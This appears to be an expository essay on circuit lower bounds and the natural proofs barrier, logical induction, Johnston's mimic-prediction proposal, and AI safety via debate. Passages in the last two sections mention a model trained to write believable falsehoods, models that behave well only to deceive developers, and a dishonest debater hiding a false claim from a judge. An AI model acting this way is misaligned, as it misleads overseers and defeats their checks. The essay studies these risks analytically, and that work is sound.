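The parity of $n$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. General circuits can compute it with $n-1$ gates that each take the parity of two bits. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser in 1981, and Miklós Ajtai independently in 1983, proved that constant-depth circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity. In these circuits, AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs, but the number of layers stays fixed as $n$ grows. Andrew Yao proved an exponential lower bound in 1985, and Johan Håstad proved a nearly optimal one in 1986.

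The central idea is to fix most of the inputs at random. In Håstad's version, the argument goes as follows:

1. Leave each input free with a small probability $p$, and set every other input to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. The circuit must now compute the parity of the free inputs, or its opposite, so the problem is as hard as before for its new size.
2. The circuit, however, becomes much simpler. An AND gate with 100 inputs outputs 0 as soon as one of them is 0. With $p = 0.1$, the chance that none of them is set to 0 is $0.55^{100}$, about $10^{-26}$.
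3. Gates with few inputs may survive. Take an OR of ANDs in which each AND has at most $w$ inputs. Håstad's switching lemma states that, after the restriction, one can rewrite it as an AND of ORs with fewer than $s$ inputs each, except with probability at most $(5pw)^s$.
4. The rewritten part now has ANDs at the top, directly below another layer of ANDs. The two layers merge, and the circuit loses a layer.
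5. Repeat until two layers remain. A two-layer circuit for parity needs gates that read every free input, since flipping an input that a gate ignores would change the parity but not the gate's output. If more than $s$ inputs are still free, this is a contradiction.

Suppose the circuit has depth $d$ and fewer than $2^s$ gates. Restrict once with $p=1/10$ and then $d-2$ times with $p=1/(10s)$. Each rewriting fails with probability at most $2^{-s}$, so there is a good chance that all of them succeed. About $n/(10^{d-1}s^{d-2})$ inputs are still free, and this exceeds $s$ unless $s$ is at least $n^{1/(d-1)}/10$. The circuit therefore needs roughly

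$$2^{\,n^{1/(d-1)}/10}$$

gates. For a million inputs and three layers that is about $2^{100}$, whereas a circuit with no limit on depth needs only 999,999 two-bit parity gates. Splitting the inputs into blocks gives constant-depth circuits for parity of about $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}}$ gates, so only the constant in the exponent was left to improve.

### Monotone circuits and counting gates

In 1985 Razborov proved a bound for clique itself, though only for monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Such circuits can solve the problem because adding edges to a graph never destroys a clique. Razborov replaced each gate with a simpler approximation that only checks for cliques on a limited list of small groups of vertices. Each replacement introduces few errors on a chosen set of test graphs, but the final approximation is wrong about many of them, so the circuit must have many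 gates. Razborov's bound was slightly more than polynomial, and Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana improved it to exponential in 1987.

Also in 1987, Razborov and Roman Smolensky extended the constant-depth results to circuits with parity gates. Random restrictions fail there because fixing some of a parity gate's inputs leaves the parity of the rest, or its negation. Their method instead approximates the circuit by a low-degree polynomial modulo 2. The parity of a random subset of bits approximates their OR. If all the bits are 0, the parity is 0; otherwise it is 1 with probability 1/2. Combining $k$ such parities reduces the chance of error to $2^{-k}$ and gives a polynomial of degree $k$, so a circuit with $d$ layers becomes a polynomial of degree at most $k^d$. No polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt n$ agrees with the majority function on nearly all $n$-bit inputs, so a small circuit of this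 kind can't compute majority. Smolensky proved similar results for gates that count modulo any prime.

The obvious next step was to allow gates that count modulo 6. The method fails for these gates because it requires that two nonzero numbers never multiply to 0, but 2 times 3 is 0 modulo 6.

| Year | Restricted circuits | General circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | | $2n$ |
| 1977 | | $2.5n$ |
| 1981–83 | Parity, constant depth: more than polynomial | |
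| 1984 | | $3n$ |
| 1985 | Clique, monotone: more than polynomial | |
| 1986 | Parity, constant depth: near-optimal | |
| 1987 | Majority, constant depth with parity gates: exponential | |
| 2011 | Constant depth with any fixed modulus: a bound for NEXP | |
| 2022 | | $3.1n$ |
| 2026 | Depth three: past Håstad's exponent | $3.5n$, then $n(\log n)^{\eta}$ |

The right-hand column gives the best bounds for an explicit function, leaving out lower-order terms.

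### Natural proofs

Razborov and Rudich asked what the successful proofs had in common. Each of them, apart from those about monotone circuits, implicitly uses a property of Boolean functions that meets three conditions:

- It is constructive: given a function's full table of $2^n$ outputs, an algorithm can check for the property in time polynomial in the size of the table.
- It is large: a random function has the property with a probability of at least about one over a polynomial in $2^n$.
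- It is useful: no function with the property has small circuits of the kind in question.

They called a proof that uses such a property "natural". For parity, the property could be that the function never becomes constant when one fixes all but a certain number of its inputs. Testing this means checking at most $3^n$ restrictions, since each input is 0, 1 or free, and $3^n$ is about the 1.6th power of the table's size. Random functions almost always have the property. For a random function of 20 inputs, the chance that there is a way to fix 14 of them that makes it constant is below one in ten billion. Small constant-depth circuits can't compute a function with the property, because for each such circuit some restriction of this kind makes its output constant.

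The barrier concerns natural proofs against general circuits of polynomial size. It assumes the existence of pseudorandom functions, which Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined in 1984. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit with a secret key built into it, and nobody without the key can efficiently tell its outputs from random ones. If a natural property were useful against all small circuits, a random function would have the property noticeably often, but a pseudorandom function would never have it, because it has a small circuit. Checking for the property would therefore distinguish the two.

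The check takes time $2^{O(n)}$, which sounds slow, but the key can be much longer than the input. With a key of $k=n^2$ bits, the attack takes only $2^{O(\sqrt k)}$ steps, compared with $2^k$ for trying every key. Razborov and Rudich therefore assumed that there are pseudorandom functions that withstand attacks of $2^{k^\varepsilon}$ steps for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis does not by itself refute this assumption, since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

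Somewhat paradoxically, a natural proof that some problem is hard would provide an algorithm for breaking ciphers, whose security depends on other problems being hard. Valiant's 1984 argument about learning has the same structure, with a learning algorithm in place of the property that a natural proof uses.

The theorem allows proofs that fail one of the first two conditions, for example by using a feature of one particular function that random functions lack, so it doesn't suggest that P versus NP is unprovable. Razborov and Rudich gave some evidence that largeness is hard to avoid. Their evidence concerns formal complexity measures, which assign each function a number that grows in a controlled way as one combines functions. Any such measure that gives a strong bound for one function also gives one for a large share of all functions.

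### What an observer could have known in 1987

Someone who looked only at the rate of success in 1987 would have been very optimistic. In six years the bound for parity had gone from barely more than polynomial to nearly optimal, and two new methods had appeared. The program would have ranked near the top on Laudan's measure of promise, which is the rate at which a theory solves problems.

For general circuits, the best lower bound had risen only from $2n$ to $3n$ since 1974, through case analysis that used neither random restrictions nor approximations. Success with restricted circuits was relevant to P versus NP only if the methods could extend to general circuits, and there were already reasons to doubt this. Parity is trivial for general circuits, so the parity proofs had relied on a weakness of shallow circuits rather than on any difficulty in parity itself.

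The clearest warning came from another bound that Razborov proved in 1985. He showed that monotone circuits need more than polynomial size to solve perfect matching, the problem of pairing up all the members of a group so that each pair is compatible. But Jack Edmonds had found a polynomial-time algorithm for matching in 1965, so polynomial-size circuits with NOT gates can solve it. NOT gates can therefore make a large difference even for a problem that doesn't seem to need them, and a monotone bound for clique is little evidence that clique is hard for general circuits.

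An observer could also have calculated how much stronger the bound needed to be. As *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) recounts, Valiant had shown in 1977 that a strong enough bound for depth three would imply a superlinear size bound for general circuits of logarithmic depth. The exponent in the depth-three bound has to grow faster than $n/\log\log n$, while Håstad's was about $\sqrt n$. For a million inputs these are about 230,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. Parity couldn't give the stronger bound because Håstad's bound for it was already nearly tight, and the same is true of every function that depends only on how many inputs are 1.

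The barrier itself was harder to foresee. The lower-bound proofs and the construction of pseudorandom functions were both in print by 1987, but nobody put them together for another seven years. With prime gaps, specialists knew the limit before the rapid progress began. With circuit lower bounds, an observer could have found good reasons for caution, but probably not a proof that the methods would fail.

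### Williams's route through algorithms

In 2011, 24 years after Smolensky's result, Ryan Williams proved a lower bound for circuits that count modulo 6. He showed that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size, with gates that count modulo any fixed number, can't solve every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP. The theorem is weak in the sense that NEXP contains problems far harder than clique, and nobody had seriously expected such simple circuits to solve them all. Williams and Cody Murray later replaced NEXP with a much smaller class, which is still larger than NP.

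The proof begins with Williams's algorithm for deciding whether a circuit of this kind ever outputs 1, which is slightly faster than trying all the inputs. If such circuits could solve everything in NEXP, then even exponentially long solutions could be described by small circuits that output any requested bit. A machine could guess one of these small circuits and use the algorithm to search for mistakes in the solution it describes. The machine would then solve certain problems faster than a theorem from the 1970s allows, which is a contradiction. That theorem rests on diagonalization, so Williams had combined the old approach with the new one.

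The argument is not natural in Razborov and Rudich's sense, because it depends on special features of NEXP rather than on a property that random functions share. It also gave researchers a new way to make progress, by finding slightly better algorithms for analysing richer circuits. Williams adds in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* that the non-existence of such algorithms can also imply circuit lower bounds, so for some problems a lower bound follows whether or not a fast algorithm exists.

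### The results of late 2026

Lower bounds for general circuits remained very difficult to prove. The record of $3n$ from 1984 had risen only to $3.1n$ by 2022, and *Short Point Lists* cites a recent preprint by Mishra and Santhanam with a bound of $3.5n$. For 20 inputs, $3.5n$ is 70 gates, while Shannon's argument shows that most functions need over 30,000. For 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) reached about $2.43n$ in November. Such small constants also matter for AI safety via debate, where small circuits limit how many queries a judge needs.

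On November 24, OpenAI posted a proof that the best exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. One step is a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI hadn't pointed out what this step implied, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026). Williams and Or Zamir noticed that it gives the first superlinear lower bound on the size of general Boolean circuits for a non-trivial explicit problem.

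The bound is $n(\log n)^\eta$, up to a constant, for some $\eta>0$. OpenAI had checked the step in Lean for a different kind of network, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied a Lean proof that translates it to Boolean circuits. For a list of $2^w$ words with $2w$ bits each, and $n$ bits in total, a circuit needs more than

$$\frac{n\,w^{\eta} - 3n}{4}$$

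gates once $w$ is large enough. The proof establishes that $\eta$ exists but gives no value for it. If $\eta$ were 0.01, the formula would be vacuous until $w$ exceeded $3^{100}$, about $5\times10^{47}$. So after four decades of small constants, the first result to pass every constant is an asymptotic guarantee of the weakest kind. It is also still far below the superpolynomial bound that P versus NP needs.

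A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved that VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The permanent of a matrix is the same sum of products as the determinant, but without the minus signs. The determinant has small algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, but Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some constant $c>0$, which grows faster than any polynomial. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had still listed a polynomial lower bound on formulas for the permanent as a notable advance.

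These proofs end in diagonalization, and in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) expects that this lets them evade the natural proofs barrier. But their relevance to P versus NP is limited because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For example, a fast randomised algorithm can tell whether such an algebraic circuit always outputs zero, but the same question about even a two-layer Boolean circuit is as hard as any problem in NP. William Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that the bound for matrix multiplication also covers arithmetic circuits, and that no such bound exists for Boolean ones.

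Experts disagree about whether a proof of P ≠ NP is near. On November 25, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote of feeling for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Fortnow wrote on December 3 that there are no good approaches and that neither people nor machines will find a proof in Fortnow's lifetime. New Scientist reported the element distinctness result the next day, and Zamir suggested that a 1% chance might now be 5%. Much of Aaronson's optimism rests on fast progress in a restricted model, as optimism did in 1987. The element distinctness bound is better evidence because it concerns general circuits, where progress had been slowest.

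### A failed route or a major result

It is fair to say that the 1980s route to separating P from NP failed. Its methods never produced a strong bound for general circuits, and the barrier gives good reason to think they can't. Researchers who spent the 1990s refining natural arguments in the hope of resolving P versus NP would have been wasting their time.

But the barrier is also one of the field's major theorems, and it won Razborov and Rudich the Gödel Prize in 2007. It replaced a vague sense of being stuck with three precise conditions, which anyone can use to check whether the barrier rules out a new idea. Gasarch writes that people want a barrier to prove that known techniques won't solve a problem, so that they know to look for new ones. The theorem also tied lower bounds to cryptography and learning. In 2016, Marco Carmosino and colleagues showed that natural proofs against some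 classes of circuits yield learning algorithms for those classes.

The second reading seems better supported because Williams's proof and the 2026 algebraic proofs all use the kind of argument that the barrier leaves open, though this doesn't show that the barrier led anyone to those proofs.

As Razborov and Rudich stated it, the barrier rules out natural proofs of superpolynomial bounds, so it doesn't explain why general bounds stayed near $3n$, or why progress was slow on shallow circuits, where natural proofs work well. Some bounds for shallow circuits did improve. In 2008, for example, Benjamin Rossman proved that constant-depth circuits need more than $n^{k/4}$ gates to find cliques of a fixed size $k$, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that this exponent doesn't depend on the depth. At depth three, though, nobody got past an exponent proportional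 to $\sqrt n$ for four decades, until OpenAI's model did in October 2026. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a key step is a new estimate for random restrictions, the technique that Furst, Saxe and Sipser used in 1981.

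## Logical induction and opinion merging as alignment guarantees in the limit

Two proposals in AI alignment rely on guarantees that, like the merging theorem, hold only in the limit: logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and David Johnston's proposal for predicting what a generative model will write. Neither guarantee comes with a rate of convergence. A short proof shows that no general rate can be computed for logical induction. A rate may well exist for Johnston's proposal, but it depends on quantities that nobody knows how to measure.

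### Uncertainty about mathematics

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture after Zhang proved a bound on prime gaps, and in *Logical Induction* they ask how much evidence the bound provides. Ordinary probability theory can't answer this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact is a theorem, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian therefore has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

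Garrabrant and colleagues all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They wanted a model of good reasoning for AI systems that predict the behaviour of computer programs, including their own. They hoped engineers could make practical systems more reliable by relating them to an ideal method that provably behaves well.

### A market in theorems

In logical induction, each sentence $\phi$ of a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, has a share that pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. On day $n$ the reasoner posts a price $P_n(\phi)$ for each share, which serves as the reasoner's probability for $\phi$. A slow theorem prover supplies a growing list of proved sentences, such as every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Traders are programs that read the prices and choose what to buy and sell in time polynomial in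 $n$.

A trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of true and false that the proved sentences have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount under any of these assignments, but can rise without limit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, for example, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents a day once the proof appeared. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

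Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover has established "$\phi$ or $\psi$", and a share of $\phi$ costs 20 cents and a share of $\psi$ costs 30. Ten shares of each cost \$5 in total and are worth at least \$10.

To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the traders into one firm. Each trader gets a spending limit and a stake in the firm, and the stakes add up to a finite total. On day $n$, the method searches for prices at which the firm's orders gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. The firm's total gains therefore stay below \$1. If any trader could make unlimited profits, its stake would make the firm's profits unlimited too, so no trader can.

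Suitable prices always exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. Without that rule, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and the market could not settle on a price. If the orders change gradually, there is some price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

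### Coherence and early recognition of patterns

The simplest consequence of the criterion is that every price converges. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similar arguments prove that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. This alone is not very impressive, because a reasoner could get the theorems right in the limit by pricing every sentence at 0 and changing the price to 1 when a proof arrives.

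More strikingly, theorems can get high prices long before anyone could prove them. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ whose proofs are extremely long. Then $P_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1, so from some day on, each $\phi_n$ has a high price by day $n$. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor eventually gives high probability to "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" without waiting for the program to finish.

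The proof again uses a trader, which buys a share in one of the theorems when the price is too low, waits for that theorem to be proved, collects \$1 and repeats. If the prices were too low infinitely often, the trader's profits would grow without limit. But the wait for each proof may be extremely long, and the result doesn't specify the day on which the prices become reliable.

### Why no general rate can be computed

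Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that nobody can fill this gap in general. Suppose a computable function $f(\phi, \varepsilon)$ gave a deadline, so that the price of any provable sentence $\phi$ stays above $1-\varepsilon$ after day $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$. One could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

1. Go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of $\phi$.
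2. Look for a missed deadline: a day $n$ and a whole number $b$ such that $n > f(\phi, 1/b)$ but the price on day $n$ is at most $1 - 1/b$.

If $\phi$ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If $\phi$ is not provable, its price settles below 1 by another theorem about logical inductors, so the second search succeeds. Either way, the procedure gives the right answer in finite time. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide provability for theories such as arithmetic, so $f$ can't be computable.

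Any computable deadline therefore fails for some theorem. The result covers every logical inductor, so a better algorithm won't help. This is a more serious limitation than the missing rate in the merging theorem, because stronger assumptions about the prior can supply that rate.

The construction does yield one finite bound, on how much each trader can gain. Trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars has a stake of $2^{-(k+b)}$ in the firm. The firm gains less than \$1 in total, and the other traders can cost it at most \$2, so this trader can gain at most $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. A trader that buys theorems for less than 90 cents and waits for the proofs needs a budget of \$1 and gains at least 10 cents each time. If it were number 20 on the list, it could succeed at most about 63 million times, ignoring the adjustments needed to make its orders gradual. Different stakes could reduce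 that number but would not shorten the wait for a proof, and other theorems in the sequence may be mispriced in the meantime. The bound on a Bayesian learner's total error has the same defect.

The impossibility proof doesn't rule out convergence rates for narrower classes of sentences. If the proofs in a class are never longer than some computable limit, an exhaustive search can decide provability, and the argument doesn't apply. A useful theorem would have to give a day, well before such a search ends, by which the prices are accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as a source of open problems. They described their own algorithm as having "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds".

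### Bounded agents

Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, made a similar complaint in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Critch and Krueger (2020) pointed out that the theory gives no upper bounds on a reasoner's capabilities and no effective estimates of how much computation it needs for particular tasks. They wanted such numbers for uses like checking that an overseer's abilities match the AI system's, given the computing power available to each.

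Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, supplied part of what was missing. Their theory concerns decisions instead of beliefs. In each round an agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A list of hypotheses competes to advise the agent, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to satisfy two conditions:

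- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the hypothesis must have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π. If no method within its computing limits can predict the digits, it learns to take the 0.6.

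Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by auctioning each decision to the hypothesis with the highest bid. If every hypothesis runs within a given time limit, the agent's running time exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the agent can't run within the limit itself, so the construction is close to the best possible. This clearly improves on logical induction in the computing time needed for each round, but the guarantees about behaviour are still asymptotic. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that a theory of how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist", and that learning in the limit is the most one can ask for.

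That seems right for arbitrary problems, but for simple ones their auction gives explicit numbers. Hypotheses pay for their bids out of savings, and each receives a small allowance every round so that it eventually gets a chance. The paper's example allowance is $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 after a million rounds. But suppose hypothesis 1 reliably delivers 0.5, hypothesis 10 reliably delivers 1, and the others promise nothing. The agent follows hypothesis 1 until hypothesis 10 has saved more than 0.5, which takes about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$, which also meets the conditions, it switches after about 660 rounds. The limit on the total overestimate then rises to about 3,300 over a million rounds, or 0.0033 per round. So how quickly the agent switches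 to the better hypothesis depends enormously on the choice of allowance, which the criterion leaves open.

### What the originators did next

Logical induction was meant partly as a foundation for decision theory, but this proved difficult. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that simply maximising expected reward under a logical inductor's probabilities fails, for reasons Garrabrant gave in 2017. The difficulty is working out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. *November 2019 Research Thoughts* (Demski, 2019) describes a long attempt to make one decision theory work with logical induction. Around December 2018, Demski turned to learning theory instead and found regret bounds to be the most interesting tool it offered.

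Garrabrant moved to related problems. *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview with Filan (2021), describes several years of work on the loops that arise when agents reason about themselves, using new accounts of time and abstraction. Nate Soares, another co-author, wrote that MIRI's newer research took new approaches to the same sort of problem, and that people who weren't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by it either. Critch was less enthusiastic, and in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) rated agent foundations, the field that includes logical induction, 3 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety and 8 out of 10 for educational value, while calling the scores entirely subjective.

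By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its main focus, and Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that it had eliminated its Agent Foundations team. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a staff member explained that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in this research to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good that the research existed.

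These decisions and ratings are weak evidence about logical induction, because they concern a whole field and MIRI was also changing its strategy for other reasons. Demski's change of direction is more informative, because it followed a long attempt to build on the theorem and led towards guarantees that come with a rate.

### Predicting a model by learning from the same text

In *When can a mimic surprise you?*, Johnston (2022) applies the merging theorem directly to "mimics", systems that learn to predict a sequence and then sample from their own predictions, roughly as language models do. Suppose a person and a mimic learn from the same sequence of books. If their opinions merge, they come to make the same forecast of the next book. The mimic writes by sampling from that forecast, so the person can predict what it will write by asking what the next human book would be like.

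The argument needs four assumptions:

- The mimic is approximately a Bayesian learner.
- It produces its output by sampling from its own predictions.
- Its prior and the person's overlap sufficiently; in the simplest version, they give zero probability to exactly the same events.
- The two learn from the same data.

The last assumption is plainly false if it has to cover every word of a language model's training data, since nobody reads more than a tiny part of it. Johnston answers that the person only has to forecast a few features of the text, such as a book's genre and whether it is enjoyable. This works most simply if the order of the books carries no information.

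In a follow-up post in May 2023, Johnston considers someone who wants a model to write true statements but can reward it only for statements that seem true. In ordinary text, this person mistakes 1% of false statements for true and 1% of true statements for false. If half of ordinary statements are true, 99% of those that seem true are true. But if only 1% of the model's statements were true, half of those that seemed true would be false, even with the same error rates. Training might also lead the model to write falsehoods that this person is especially likely to believe. Neither problem would arise if the person's and the model's opinions about whether statements are true and whether they seem true had merged, because seeming true would then be as good a sign of truth in the model's text as in ordinary text.

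Training must not disturb this relationship. A standard method rewards the model for good text and penalises it for moving away from its original distribution $\pi_0$, as measured by relative entropy. If $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

If we give a reward of 0 to text that seems true and an extremely negative reward to all other text, the result is the original distribution restricted to text that seems true. The fraction of seemingly true text that is actually true therefore stays the same.

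The method fails when the reward depends on the world as well as on the text. Johnston imagines training a model to write books that persuade a random reader of their thesis. Persuasive human books cover many topics, but none persuades everyone. The person training the model expects books like these, but a model under heavy pressure to succeed every time might write only books arguing that the sky is blue, because those can't fail to persuade.

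Johnston gave 45% credence to the central claim being roughly true: that fine-tuning can make a mimic's output approximately match a person's expectations in important respects, and that this is a key reason mimics can handle complex problems. Johnston warned that the figure might "swing wildly at short notice". Even 45% seems generous for the whole claim. The follow-up post concedes that precise merging doesn't happen, since language models predict the next word much better than people do but were then worse than skilled writers at long, coherent texts. That leaves agreement about simple features. A person can easily have a prior that covers all four combinations of seeming true and being true, but a model may be unable to produce true text reliably, whatever the person expects.

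For features that people can check, merging may also be unnecessary. A person can check a random sample of the model's texts that seem true and estimate what share of them are true, with the same finite-sample bound as for coin tosses. Johnston acknowledges that direct training on truth labels might work better than relying on a person's impressions. Merging would be most valuable for judgements that people can't put into words or verify, but it is also hardest to tell whether merging has occurred in those cases.

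### Whether anyone can supply the missing rate

Johnston did not address whether convergence happens in a practical length of time, and raised the further worry that some features may converge much faster than others. A model could become predictable in how well it does its task while its safety remains unpredictable. The follow-up post lists several open questions:

- Are people close enough to Bayesian when they make important decisions?
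- When does approximate merging give a bound on regret?
- Can anyone check that the priors overlap and that there is enough data?
- What happens when a model learns about causes by experiment, while people's expectations come from correlations they have observed?
- Can developers avoid models that behave well only to deceive them?

Closeness in total variation partly answers the question about regret. If the person's and the model's distributions over texts are within total variation distance $d$, their expected values for any payoff between 0 and 1 differ by at most $d$. But training selects texts that pass some test. If a share $p$ of the model's original texts pass, the distance between the two distributions after selection can be as large as $d/p$. With $d = 0.01$, that is a harmless 0.02 when half of the texts pass, but it can reach 1 when only one in a hundred does, which makes the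 guarantee vacuous. A user who wants rarer texts therefore needs the opinions to have merged more closely before selection.

There is no proof that Johnston's proposal can't have a rate of convergence, and the relative-entropy bound gives one under realizability. Suppose a person's prior gives weight $2^{-B}$ to the process that generates human text, and the person takes in a billion words. The bound guarantees an average error of at most 0.05 per word only if $B$ is below about 72 million bits, or nine megabytes. Nobody knows how to estimate $B$ for a human mind, or whether it is finite. By contrast, every part of logical induction is precise, which makes it possible to prove that a general rate can't be computed. Progress on logical induction requires restricting it to a narrower class of sentences, while Johnston's proposal needs measurements of people and models.

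Few people seem to have taken up the proposal. The page for Johnston's first post lists links from an unfinished post and a comment, both in November 2022, and from the 2023 follow-up, though work that didn't link back would not appear there. Johnston suggested an experiment that doesn't depend on a rate. The experiment would train one classifier on human text and another on a model's text, using labels from volunteers, and test both on new text from the model. If the theory is right, the gap between their scores should shrink as models get better at imitating human text. On Fleisher's view, such a test is a good reason to pursue the idea.

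## AI safety via debate and the repeated strengthening of one theorem

The first theorem about debate between AI systems is weak in a different way from the guarantees of logical induction. It guarantees an answer after a limited number of steps, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Since 2018 researchers have replaced that assumption with milder ones, but most of these improvements added a restriction on the arguments or problems the theorem covers. The latest version comes with a lower bound on the debaters' work, which holds as long as the theory treats human judgement as a black box.

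### The game and the first theorem

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the agents by self-play.

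Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but if both agents play perfectly, the side that wins is the one the complete set of arguments supports. The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider it an empirical question whether this is true in any particular setting.

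For the theorem, an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time takes the place of the human judge. Working alone, $H$ can decide problems in P. If Alice can show it a solution to check, it can decide problems in NP. If Bob can then reply with an objection, it can decide whether some solution survives every objection. With $n$ statements, perfect play answers "yes" to question $q$ exactly when

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, \dots, x_n) = 1.$$

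If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. The proof takes only two sentences because complexity theorists had known since the 1970s that these formulas capture PSPACE.

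One of the paper's examples is counting the primes below $2^n$. Alice states the total and the number in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, so Bob names a half and Alice splits it again. For $n=200$, a single number is left after 200 rounds, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge's work is easy, but the counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, or $10^{30}$ here. Alice needs that much computation to give the right total, and Bob needs a similar amount to know which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results only analogies and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

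### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had been testing debate with human debaters and judges, described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when the debaters' computing power is limited. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that both debaters know some part is wrong, but neither can tell which.

Suppose a number $N$ is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that $N$ is prime. She divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt N$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can use the Miller–Rabin test to show that $N$ is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But a method for picking the right range every time would also factor $N$, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. If Bob guesses, and Alice divides each range he picks into ten more, the chance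 that his range still contains a factor after three rounds is one in a thousand. The claim that reaches the judge is therefore almost always true, and Alice usually wins even though Bob knows that $N$ is not prime.

Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct arguments like this about physics questions. Honest arguments often looked much the same, because they too were long and a single error could ruin them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one could trust only arguments short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many errors. The theorems of 2025 and 2026 make the second condition precise.

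### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power. In their model it needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent's time is unlimited. They represent human judgement as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from their training, so only the judge's questions use people's time.

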